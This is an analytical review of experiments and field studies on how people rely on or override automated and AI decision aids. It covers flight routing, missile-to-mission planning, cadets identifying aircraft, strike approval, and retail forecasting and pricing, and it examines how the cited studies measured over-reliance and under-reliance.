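The drop in performance isn't enough to show anchoring, because a perfect tool leaves no errors to miss. Suppose someone checks 100 truck allocations, catches half of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one. With a perfect tool, all 100 judgments are correct. With a tool that is 40% accurate, 60 allocations are wrong and the person catches 30 of them, so only 70 judgments are correct. The score falls by 30 points even though the person is equally careful with both tools. To isolate anchoring, an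 experiment would need a group that worked through the same scenarios without seeing any recommendation. If that group made fewer of the tool's particular mistakes, the recommendation would be the likely cause.

Even so, the result fits Lee and See's distinction between calibration and resolution, since a user can know how often a tool is wrong without knowing which truck is in the wrong place.

It may also matter whether the tool recommends a decision or only organises the information. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested this in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Participants chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. Some forms of support arranged the data, while others ranked or recommended possible engagements. Reliable support made people faster. When the more reliable version of the tool made a mistake,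 people's decisions suffered more if it had recommended an engagement than if it had only arranged the data. With the less reliable version, both kinds of support led to worse decisions.

One possible explanation is that people given arranged data must still compare the options themselves, as the sketching-only pilots had to, whereas a ranked list does the comparison for them.

Layton and colleagues suggest a compromise for flight planning. The computer could show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. It could also warn of routes that pass too close to a developing storm, or leave them out. They point out that pilots might then fixate on the two routes shown and miss a better third one, or fail to notice that both are poor. Their experiment didn't test any of these designs.

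### Plans with several acceptable answers

Researchers can't always score a plan as right or wrong, as they can an answer about whether a tumour is present. For example, in the fourth flight-planning case, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans met a single storm moving slowly north-east near Dallas. The northern route was about 3 minutes shorter and used 368 pounds (about 2%) less fuel. The southern route was safer if the storm behaved unexpectedly, and it followed the pilots' usual rule of passing upwind of thunderstorms.

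The tool suggested going north. Of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions, seven went north, two went south, and one kept to the original path at a higher altitude. If a researcher counts the northern route as right, three of the ten wrongly rejected it, and the under-reliance rate is 30%. If the researcher decides that the extra safety was worth 3 minutes, the same choices give an over-reliance rate of 70%, because seven of the ten followed a wrong suggestion. Layton and colleagues don't count either choice as a mistake and see the case as evidence that pilots need the freedom to make their own plans.

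Acceptance rates from real operations are also hard to interpret. When Alaska Airlines tried a route-suggestion tool for six months from mid-2020, its dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions, according to Aerospace America. This doesn't necessarily mean they relied on the tool too little, since many of the routes they kept may have been just as good, or may have reflected information the software lacked.

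Experimenters can avoid this by giving each plan a score instead of calling it right or wrong. That allows for several good plans, but someone has to decide how much weight to give each quality. In Case 4, a score based mostly on fuel would favour the northern route, while giving enough weight to the storm risk would favour the southern one. Experimenters should therefore check whether the main result still holds under other reasonable weights.

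Planning also gives people fewer chances to learn from their mistakes. In many detection experiments, participants can find out within seconds whether the alarm was real. The quality of a route over Texas depends on what the storms do later, and a risky route often causes no trouble. If the gap between two storms closes on one flight in five, a pilot who takes such a gap five times has about a 33% chance of getting through every time, and might then reasonably conclude that the tool's suggestions are safe. In the experiment, nobody flew the routes. The researchers judged the eastern route to be poor based on the weather, which is fairer than judging it by an outcome that depends partly on luck, but leaves out whatever pilots would have learned from the flight.

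### Strike planning and time pressure

Military strike planning has some of the same structure. A planner must match a limited number of missiles to a list of missions. Some requirements are absolute, such as having the right warhead for the target, and others are preferences, such as covering the most important missions first.

Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe two displays for matching missiles to missions. The more basic one gave planners detailed tables with simple filters. The more automated one used graphics and a search algorithm that narrowed the possible matches. Military personnel who tried the displays generally agreed that the basic one caused too much work, but they felt the automated one didn't provide enough detail for them to understand the problem fully. These were preliminary reactions, so they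 don't show which display led to better plans.

In the same work, people controlling simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight performed markedly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets appeared slowly or quickly. The participants did no manual flying and stepped in only for high-level planning and supervision, so taking away the manual work didn't remove the limit on their attention.

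In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested what planners do when time runs short. They analysed data from 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each person matched missiles to missions in two scenarios, either by hand or with an automatic matching function. The function's solution always met the requirements for warheads and navigation equipment, but it usually wasn't the best available.

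Both scenarios lasted five minutes. In the low-pressure one, nothing unexpected happened. In the high-pressure one, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the missions' order of priority, leaving participants 90 seconds to rework the plan.

Time pressure doubled the odds of making more use of the automatic function (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). For example, if half the participants would have called the function without pressure, doubled odds would mean that about two thirds did so under pressure. The researchers found no significant change in the quality of the plans, which they scored on how many missions got a missile, weighted by priority, and on two preferences about the missiles used. Three sequences of actions that made up about 85% of what people did on the screen didn't change significantly either.

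Boussemart and colleagues offer two explanations for the unchanged quality. The pressure may have been too mild to matter, or the automatic function may have compensated for it. Nobody had to replan in 90 seconds without the function, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also doesn't measure over-reliance, because the automatic plans never broke an absolute requirement and the researchers counted how often people used the function, not how often they accepted a bad plan.

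Some participants under-relied on the function, refusing to use it because they didn't know how it worked and the researchers had described it as suboptimal. They thought they could do better by hand. They seemed to struggle most when the orders changed, although this comes from the researchers' observations, not the statistical analysis. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the function after the new orders arrived, but had been under too much pressure to think straight. Time pressure may therefore push some people towards a tool while stopping others from using it when it would help most.

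The participant with the highest score in the high-pressure scenario trusted the function and considered its answers good enough. After the new orders arrived, this participant ran it again and changed the assignment of a pair of missiles. This is only one person, but accepting most of a plan and improving a small part of it is sensible when there are only 90 seconds to work.

Most of those who avoided the function also said that learning it wasn't worth the effort. In such a short experiment, they might have been right. Suppose that learning a tool takes 10 minutes and saves 2 minutes on each plan. A user would need to make five plans to recover the time spent learning it, and these participants made only two. A staff officer who makes plans every day would have more reason to learn it. Participants also did better early in their second scenario than in their first, which suggests that the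 training had been too brief. The results are therefore a better guide to how people treat an unfamiliar tool than to how they treat a familiar one.

### Soldiers and students choosing a convoy route

Experiments often use students because they are easy to recruit, which is a problem if trained planners behave differently. *Leading the Convoy* compared 126 undergraduates (average age 19) with 29 members of special operations forces (average age 38) who were attending an education programme at a U.S. Army base.

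Each participant chose a route for a convoy using software that presented two conflicting recommendations, one from an automated tool and one from a human source. Participants could follow either recommendation or choose a different route.

A significantly larger share of the military group chose the route that nobody had recommended (*p* = 0.011). The students followed the automated tool somewhat more often (*p* = 0.11), and the two groups followed the human advice at similar rates (*p* = 0.7), but neither difference was significant. The study also reports a significant overall difference and gives its chi-square statistic as 0.028. A statistic that small would mean almost no difference between the groups, so 0.028 is presumably the *p*-value.

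The military group also reported a lower workload than the students (32 points compared with 46) and saw less risk in the situation. If the task was easier for them, they may have had more attention left to work out their own route. They may also have been more confident in their own judgment, or more used to receiving bad advice. The two groups differed in age, training and experience, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

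The result in *Leading the Convoy* suggests that findings from students may not carry over to experienced soldiers, and that an experiment with students could exaggerate how readily soldiers follow a tool. It doesn't show that the military group chose better, because the paper reports whose advice people relied on but not how many of them rejected a good route. If one of the two recommendations was sound, ignoring both was a mistake.

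None of these experiments had serious stakes. The convoy carried no soldiers, the pilots carried no passengers, and the best strike planner could win a $60 gift certificate. People might check a plan more carefully if lives depended on it. They might also follow a recommendation more readily if they expected to be blamed for overruling it. Experiments without such consequences can't show which effect would be larger.

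### Planning with language models

The tools in the flight and strike experiments were older optimisation programs with fairly predictable limits. The strike-planning function could miss the best match, but it never assigned the wrong kind of warhead. The flight tool did not account for uncertainty in any forecast, so a pilot who knew this could have learned which routes to question. Plans from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, are less predictable. Unless other software checks its output, a language model can break an absolute requirement in one line of an otherwise sensible plan, and the mistake may be worded as fluently as the rest.

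Few experiments appear to have planted mistakes in a language model's plan and counted how many planners follow them, even in 2025 and 2026. A U.S. Air Force test comes closest. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that AI produced more courses of action than a human team, and did so faster, but that not all of them were viable. One official gave the example of a plan that matched a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without accounting for cloudy weather.

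"Hallucination" usually means that a language model has made something up, but the fault in this example was leaving out a relevant condition. Older software can do that just as easily, as the flight tool did with uncertain forecasts. The official concluded that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. But the results in TWZ's account concern the quality of the plans, so they don't show how many of the unworkable ones a planner would catch. The trial at Nellis Air Force Base doesn't show this either.

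The flight experiment could be adapted to answer this question. Researchers could give experienced planners a language model's plan with one serious flaw, showing it to half of them before they look at the task and to the other half after they have drafted their own plan. If anchoring is a large part of the problem, more people in the first group should accept the flaw. A third group that never saw the model's plan would show how often planners make the same mistake unaided.

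Chatbots could reduce anchoring or make it worse, depending on how people use them. A planner can ask for three different plans almost as easily as for one, which would allow something like the comparison that Layton and colleagues recommended. But planners may more often ask for one plan and then request small changes to it. If so, each new version would start from the first, and the planner might never consider going around the other side of the storm.

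## Experiments on how soldiers and cadets treat AI advice

The experiments on flight and strike planning mostly tested pilots, dispatchers and students. Newer studies gave cadets and serving soldiers AI advice on military decisions, and most report that participants rejected the advice more often than they followed it blindly. The decisions were narrower than planning, since participants identified an aircraft, approved a strike or decided whether to fire. Some of the published percentages may overstate rejection, because one study appears to count people who already agreed with the advice as having rejected it.

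### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. Each person did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten harder rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden.

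Participants gave their own answer first. In eight of the nine experimental conditions, a team member then suggested an identification, and the participant could switch or keep the original answer. The researchers described this team member as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

Participants switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, or nearly half of the rounds in which the advice disagreed with their first answer. Horowitz and Kahn made the advice right or wrong at random, and there were only two possible answers, so the advice disagreed with about half of all first answers regardless of how good participants were at the task.

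Horowitz and Kahn measured knowledge of AI by combining each person's familiarity with it, experience of using it and answers to two quiz questions into a score from 0 to 1. They expected something like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They predicted that people with no background in AI would avoid it, people with a little would rely on it too much, and people with a lot would fall somewhere in between. The main result was that, in their fitted model, the chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20% at the lowest score to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the highest.

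The fall is less certain than the rise. The published coefficients put the peak at a score of about 0.42, but three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so the falling part of the curve depends on a small minority. The 16% is for a perfect score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest score, 0.86, the same coefficients give about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The unadjusted switching rates also peak, but earlier, near the average score, and then fall and level out. There is probably a hump, but it is only a few percentage points high.

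Half of the advice was right, so switching also isn't the same as over-reliance. Among participants who did poorly in practice, they found that the share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than creating one, rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This is better evidence than the curve for the claim that knowing about AI helps people use it.

Participants who got every practice round wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

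### West Point cadets and their civilian peers

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Kahn and colleagues compared errors only in the five easier rounds, and only when participants had AI advice. In these rounds, participants could see enough of the wings and tail to check the answer. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the rounds, and the public in 9.0%. The two groups rejected right advice about equally often, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public.

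Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated than the public's. They suggest that the cadets' training may be the reason, but say they can't prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were volunteers who received a little course credit, and 72% were men, compared with 43% of the public sample. They took the survey three years after the public sample did, when people had seen much more of AI.

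The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public. Someone who can see that an aircraft is friendly has less reason than someone who is guessing to change their answer when an adviser calls it an enemy.

Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, along with age, sex, attitudes to AI and AI background. Cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice, with a predicted rate of 8.3% compared with 18.2% for the public. But the adjustment may not capture the full effect of skill. Participants could only switch to a wrong answer if their first answer was right, so skilled participants had more chances to make this error. If they were also less inclined to make it, the two effects could cancel out and make skill look unimportant.

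The Horowitz and Kahn curve doesn't clearly explain the gap either. Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets start further along it, with an average AI background score of 0.41 compared with 0.25 for the public. But the fitted curve peaks at almost 0.41, so it would predict *more* switching by the cadets than by the public. On the unadjusted curve, 0.41 is past the peak. The comparison is also rough, because Kahn and colleagues calculated the scores somewhat differently.

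Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when testing was described as still under way. Whether the adviser was described as a human or an AI made almost no difference. Paying attention to testing is a good habit when the description is true, but in this experiment the advice was equally likely to be right under either description of the testing.

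Those switching rates are better for comparing conditions than for judging how often people switched overall. The paper's summary statistics give rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about twice the 6.5% and 11.6% in its comparison of conditions. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

### The denominators in the cadet study

The denominator of the 3.9% figure includes both right and wrong recommendations, so the figure is not an over-reliance rate and does not mean that cadets followed about one wrong recommendation in 25.

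Kahn and colleagues report 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for the public, which are close to the totals expected for all AI advice, right and wrong together. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 rounds. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560.

About half of that advice was wrong. Counting only that half in the denominator doubles the rates and brings them close to those from the regression, which covered only rounds with wrong advice.

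| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to match wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of the half with wrong advice | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Predicted by the regression | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| As a share of the half with right advice | 89% | 90% |

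The last row is hard to believe. Cadets who could usually identify the aircraft unaided would not reject right advice 89% of the time.

The likely explanation is that Kahn and colleagues count participants as following advice only if they *switch* their answer to match it. If a cadet says "enemy", the AI correctly says "enemy" too, and the cadet keeps the answer, the round counts as a rejection of right advice and therefore as algorithm aversion.

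The paper also describes limiting the analysis to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, which would exclude rounds where the participant already agreed with the advice. But contradictions occur in about half of all rounds, so this limit would have left roughly 260 rounds for the cadets instead of 516. The coding rules don't cover participants who already agreed, so it is unclear whether the aversion figures include those rounds. Judging by the totals, they probably do.

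If so, the true rate could vary widely. Suppose the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice. In the roughly 258 rounds with correct advice, they would already have agreed with it in 199 and disagreed in 59. They switched in about 29, so they would have rejected the advice in the other 30, or 51% of the disagreements. The rate would be 62% if their first answers were right 70% of the time, and 26% if they were right 85% of the time. The time limits and partly hidden aircraft could easily have changed their accuracy by that much.

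This also undermines the finding that the two groups were equally averse. Cadets were probably right more often at the start and so had fewer corrections to reject, which means that the same total could reflect a much larger share of the corrections they received. The same problem affects the paper's conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups.

The wrong-advice figures have the opposite problem. If a cadet wrongly says "enemy" and the AI wrongly agrees, keeping that answer seems to count as correctly rejecting bad advice. The cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, so wrong advice would have contradicted a right answer in about 199 rounds. They switched to the AI's answer in 20 of those, or 10%, which is still low but is a better estimate than 3.9% of how often misleading advice misled them. The same calculation for the public, using their practice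 score, gives about 35%. If the practice scores are a fair guide, the gap between the groups would be wider than in the published figures.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their own first answers. An experimenter could avoid much of the problem by reporting only the cases where the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer, and splitting them by which of the two was right.

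### Israeli personnel approving strikes

Recognising an aircraft takes seconds and has a right answer, whereas approving a strike also involves judging how much harm to civilians is acceptable. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross studied this decision in *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026). They built a close replica of an AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

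*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. Shereshevsky and his co-authors found no evidence of automation bias, but he warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

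Here, aversion means a difference in how people respond to two sources. In a hypothetical example, personnel approve 60% of strikes when an officer provides the information and 50% when the system does. The 10-point gap shows that the source matters, but not which group decides better. If 55% of the strikes were justified, the first group would be approving too many and the second too few. If only 40% were justified, both groups would be approving too many, but aversion would bring the second group closer to the right number.

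For the same reason, the result doesn't rule out over-reliance. Personnel might be more cautious about the system than about an officer and still miss most of its mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to plant errors in the system's recommendations and count how many the participants caught, as in the aircraft experiments.

The researchers also tested "explainable AI" features as a possible remedy. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, these features reduced the aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations. Shereshevsky describes them as more detailed information and says they eliminated the gap between the human and AI conditions. A commenter on Schneier's post who had looked at the paper wrote that the strike scenarios in the second experiment came with three points of source data. If that is right,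 the remedy was close to source transparency.

The result is encouraging, but it could have several explanations. In the hypothetical example, the gap would close if the extra information persuaded people to trust the AI, so that approval of the system's strikes rose from 50% to 60%. It would also close if the information made people more critical of the officers, so that approval of the officers' strikes fell from 60% to 50%.

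Three supporting facts might also make a strike look better justified regardless of where they came from. To separate the effect of provenance from that of extra detail, researchers could give all participants the same facts but show only half the participants the source and date of each fact. Some sources could be weak, such as a single informant's report from three weeks earlier. If showing the sources helped people judge, approval should fall for weakly supported strikes and rise for well-supported ones. If approval rose for both, the display would be reducing aversion by making people less careful.

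The reader's comment suggests that the source data appeared only in the second experiment. If so, the comparison with and without sources is between two experiments, and other differences between them might have contributed to the result. The abstract and Shereshevsky's essay give no approval rates, so they don't show whether the original gap was large enough to matter in practice.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

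In the Israeli study, people seem to have considered the system's recommendation before discounting it. In an Australian experiment, participants may have ignored the AI altogether.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024 (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each trainee played the operator of a remote gun protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which an unknown person carried a weapon in some and a phone or camera in others. Their orders allowed them to fire, by clicking a mouse, only after positively identifying hostile intent.

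Some clips had labels imitating the output of object-recognition software, and the rest had none. The labels were right in some clips and wrong in others. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision.

Labels could have helped considerably in the series of clips where the person carried a rifle or a camera. If the researchers' model is an ordinary logistic regression, its estimates for the clearer footage imply that participants decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the person carried a camera. They would therefore have shot most of the people carrying cameras, and correct labels didn't noticeably reduce this. In the other series, where the person carried a gun or a phone, participants were right about 95% of the time, so labels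 could do little to improve their decisions.

The sample of 81 people was fairly small, so a non-significant result doesn't rule out a real effect. For the clearer footage in the camera series, the estimated effect of correct labels was 0.00 with a standard error of 0.21. That is compatible with correct labels raising the odds of a right decision by about half, or lowering them by about a third, relative to the average. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but a useful one is still possible.

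Dobos and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first is that they had told participants the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to disregard them. The second is that people tend to trust what they see over information from an unfamiliar device, especially when the stakes are high. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and a decision to shoot doesn't show whether the participant read the label. Leaving out the warning for half of the group would help test the first explanation, and recording eye movements would help show who read the labels.

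Ignoring every label produces no over-reliance and complete under-reliance. Whether this is a mistake depends on how often the labels are right. If right and wrong labels were equally common, a participant who ignored them lost very little.

### The conditions under which senior officers trust AI

The participants in these experiments were at the start of their careers or making tactical decisions, but the officers who will decide how headquarters use planning tools are older and more senior. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them between 36 and 55.

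Lushenko used a conjoint survey, in which the researcher varies several features of a scenario at once and estimates the effect of each. Every officer rated nine versions of a scenario in which the US Army uses a new AI technology in a large war. The versions differed in nine ways, including the AI's purpose, precision, degree of autonomy and regulator, and the number of civilian deaths.

The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Going from moderate to maximum precision raised trust by 0.11, or a little under half a step on the original scale. Using AI to collect intelligence rather than to conduct strikes raised it by 0.07. The officers also trusted AI more when it left people some control and when international rules governed its use.

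The officers tended to trust AI for some military uses. Their average trust was 0.68 for intelligence collection and 0.66 for protecting forces, both above the neutral midpoint of 0.5. One officer wrote of trusting AI more "for operations other than strikes, like humanitarian relief".

This fits the Israeli finding that aversion grows with the expected harm to civilians, but a survey of trust can't show what the officers would do with a particular recommendation. In the cadet study, for example, neither the cadets' attitudes to AI nor their background in it predicted who would follow wrong advice.

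### Reasons for the high rates of rejection

Earlier researchers on automation mostly worried that people accepted too much of its advice. One reason the newer studies found people accepting too little is that participants in the aircraft experiments answered before they saw the advice. The researchers then reminded them of their answer, so following the AI meant admitting a mistake. By contrast, the pilots who received automatic suggestions in Layton and colleagues' study saw the tool's route first.

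The advice was also easier to check. A cadet who doubted the AI could look at the wing tips, and the Australian participants could look at the person's hands. On Lyell and Coiera's account, people should over-rely less when checks are this easy.

The reliability of the adviser matters even more. In the aircraft experiments the AI was right only half the time, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers. A cadet who is right 77% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would be right in 77% of their disagreements and should ignore the AI. If the AI were right 95% of the time, it would be right in 85% of their disagreements, and the cadet should usually switch. A count of rejected right answers does not distinguish a sensible refusal to switch in the first case from a serious error in the second.

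Participants also had little time to become complacent. The cadets took about 12 minutes to finish the survey, and no participant in the aircraft studies had received months of good recommendations. Earlier studies found more automation bias with tools that were consistently accurate than with tools whose accuracy varied. These experiments didn't reproduce the experience of using a planning tool that has been right for a whole season.

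In the strike experiment, rejecting the advice was also the cautious choice. Declining to approve a strike avoids the immediate risk of killing civilians, so a person who is unsure has a reason to say no. A logistics officer who rejects a resupply plan still has to get the fuel to the unit. Under-reliance may therefore be less common when a rejected plan has to be replaced the same day.

### From judging a target to judging a plan

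Participants in these studies chose between two answers about one aircraft, one strike or one person, or rated their trust in a technology. They didn't have to build or repair a plan. They couldn't keep most of a recommendation and change the rest, and they never had to notice a conflict between two parts of a plan that each looked fine alone.

Getting the protection of answering first would take much more time in a headquarters. Giving an opinion about an aircraft takes 10 seconds, but drafting a complete air plan before opening the tool's version would use up the time the tool was supposed to save. Planners could still write down a few judgments in advance, such as which targets matter most or which road they would avoid. These studies don't show whether this would make them more critical of the rest of the tool's plan.

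The experiments also mostly leave out errors of omission, in which people miss a problem when the system doesn't flag it. Kahn and colleagues couldn't measure these errors because participants couldn't revise their answers in the aircraft rounds without advice. A staff that relies on software to flag conflicts may be at greater risk from conflicts the software doesn't flag than from bad advice.

The danger in these experiments was imaginary, as in the planning experiments, so neither set of studies can show how real stakes would affect reliance. Soldiers also work under orders, and Kahn and colleagues point out that if a headquarters' procedures call for more trust in an AI than its accuracy warrants, staff will follow bad advice even if none of them has automation bias.

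## Planning systems observed in daily use

Researchers studying planning tools in daily use have to work out afterwards whether a person was right to change a plan, because nobody has planted known errors in it as they would in a laboratory. This is easier in civil companies, where the software often stores both the original recommendation and the person's change, and a bad decision shows up as lost sales or wasted time. Armed forces publish little data of this kind, so outsiders learn about military planning tools in daily use mostly from auditors, policy researchers and journalists.

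### Forecasters who adjust the software's forecast

A company deciding how much to make or stock usually starts with a sales forecast. Software extrapolates from past sales, then staff from marketing, sales and production review the figures and change any they disagree with. They may know, for example, about a coming promotion that the software doesn't account for. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 of these forecasts from four companies with actual sales.

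Forecasts are unusually good material for studying overrides. Once the month is over, the researcher can calculate the error of the forecast that staff discarded as well as the error of the one they used. Most plans don't allow this, because nobody carries out the rejected plan. (Even with forecasts the comparison isn't perfect, since a company that makes too little can't sell more than it made.)

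In three of the four companies, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than raising it.

An earlier working paper on the same research, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives more detail. Three of the companies were manufacturers (of pharmaceuticals, food and household products) that forecast monthly, and the fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly. The manufacturers' staff changed about 70% of the forecasts and the retailer's staff about 10%. The table shows how far the changed forecasts were from actual sales, as a percentage of sales. The averages leave out the most extreme errors.

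| | Average error: software | Average error: after change | Median error: software | Median error: after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

When the manufacturers' staff raised a forecast, the median error fell but the average error rose, because a minority of the increases were so far off that they outweighed the benefit of the rest. The retailer's staff roughly doubled the error when they raised a forecast.

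Part of the problem was that staff often changed forecasts in the wrong direction. When the retailer's staff raised a forecast slightly, sales exceeded the software's prediction only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. The direction was right for 61% of large increases and 82% of large reductions. Fildes and colleagues treat the size of a change as a rough guide to how reliable staff thought their information was, which suggests that staff made most small changes without information they considered reliable.

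An adjustment in the right direction can also be too large. If the software forecasts 100 units and the company sells 120, any adjusted forecast between 100 and 140 is closer to actual sales than the software's, so an increase makes the forecast less accurate only if it is more than twice the size needed. About 66% of the manufacturers' increases and 83% of the retailer's left the forecast above actual sales, either because sales didn't exceed the software's forecast or because they exceeded it by less than staff expected.

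Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism, but pressure from coworkers may also contribute. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts when there was little sales history or a lot of uncertainty, but made them worse when they gave in to stakeholders or had the wrong incentives. For example, pressure from a sales director who wants a higher forecast can lead to an override that isn't based on new information about demand.

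Some of the helpful changes reflect poor software more than good judgment. When the retailer's staff lowered a forecast, the median error was 25.0% for the software's forecast and 20.9% for the staff's. Assuming that the latest week's sales would repeat gave a median error of only 14.7%. The staff were right to distrust those forecasts, but the company could have gained more by replacing the forecasting method.

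### Stock, boxes and prices

For decisions other than forecasts, researchers usually need an experiment to find out what would have happened without the override. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports one at a retailer of replacement car parts, where buyers could overrule the software used to decide what to stock. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes the study as a randomised controlled trial.

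The buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. The losses came from products that were mature or in decline. A likely reason is that software has little data to learn from when a product is new. A buyer might know that a popular car model is about to come out of warranty, so independent garages will soon want parts for it. For a brake pad that has sold steadily for ten years, the sales record already contains most of what the buyer knows.

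The average loss is therefore a poor reason to ban all overrides. In a hypothetical example, growing products bring in 20% of profit, and overrides raise the profit on them by 4%. If overrides still reduce total profit by 5.77%, they must cut the profit on everything else by about 8.2%. If the company allowed overrides only for growing products, its total profit would be 0.8% higher than with the software alone.

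*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (2021) is about warehouse packers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where software specifies which items go in which box, and in what order. Packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by choosing a larger box, and these departures made packing slower overall.

*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* separates two causes of packers' deviations from the software's instructions. In "information deviations", the packer knows something the software doesn't and finds a better solution. For example, a packer might see that a soft toy won't squash into the space the software has calculated for it. In "complexity deviations", the packer can't or won't follow a complicated instruction exactly. Using a larger box saves the packer some thought, although the items might have fitted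 in the smaller one.

To address this, Alibaba changed the software to account for which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the new version or the old one. For the packages that the new version targeted, workers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time, compared with 29.5% under the old version, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, puts the potential saving at more than $2.6 million a year.

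Nobody had to persuade the packers to trust the software more. Override rates can fall because the tool's plans have changed to suit its users, as well as because users have come to trust the tool more, which matters when these rates are used to measure reliance.

At the Spanish fashion chain Zara, one manager runs each country's clearance sales and may set hundreds of prices a week. In 2008 Zara tested a tool that recommends prices, and clearance revenue in the two pilot countries rose by 5.8%. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied the tool's wider rollout. During the winter 2010 sales, managers followed 61.0% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in countries where a franchise ran them.

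When managers departed from the tool's recommendation, they usually set a lower price. Their old rule of thumb was to divide the remaining stock by weekly sales and cut the price if the stock would outlast the sale. Suppose a shop has 600 dresses at €20, sells 50 a week, and has eight weeks left. It will sell 400 dresses for €8,000 and have 200 left over. If it had to cut the price to €12 to sell all 600, it would earn only €7,200. A manager following the old rule would cut the price, even though the shop would earn more by keeping it at €20.

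The pattern of overrides fits this habit. Managers in Zara's own-store countries were about 0.9 percentage points more likely to override the tool for each extra week that the stock would last, and 2.6 points more likely for each extra price category within a product group, perhaps because merging categories left them fewer prices to set later. Franchise managers tended to override slightly less when they had more prices to set, though this evidence is weaker. A heavier workload may therefore lead some people to return to their old methods and others to leave the decisions to the tool.

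Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca treat the overrides mainly as resistance to change. Managers' pay rose with revenue, which the tool was designed to maximise, so a conflict of goals doesn't explain the overrides. But the researchers didn't calculate what each override cost or identify any products for which the managers knew better, though there may have been some, such as coats in a country with an unexpected cold spell. They also couldn't tell whether a manager whose price matched the recommendation had been persuaded by it or had already chosen that price.

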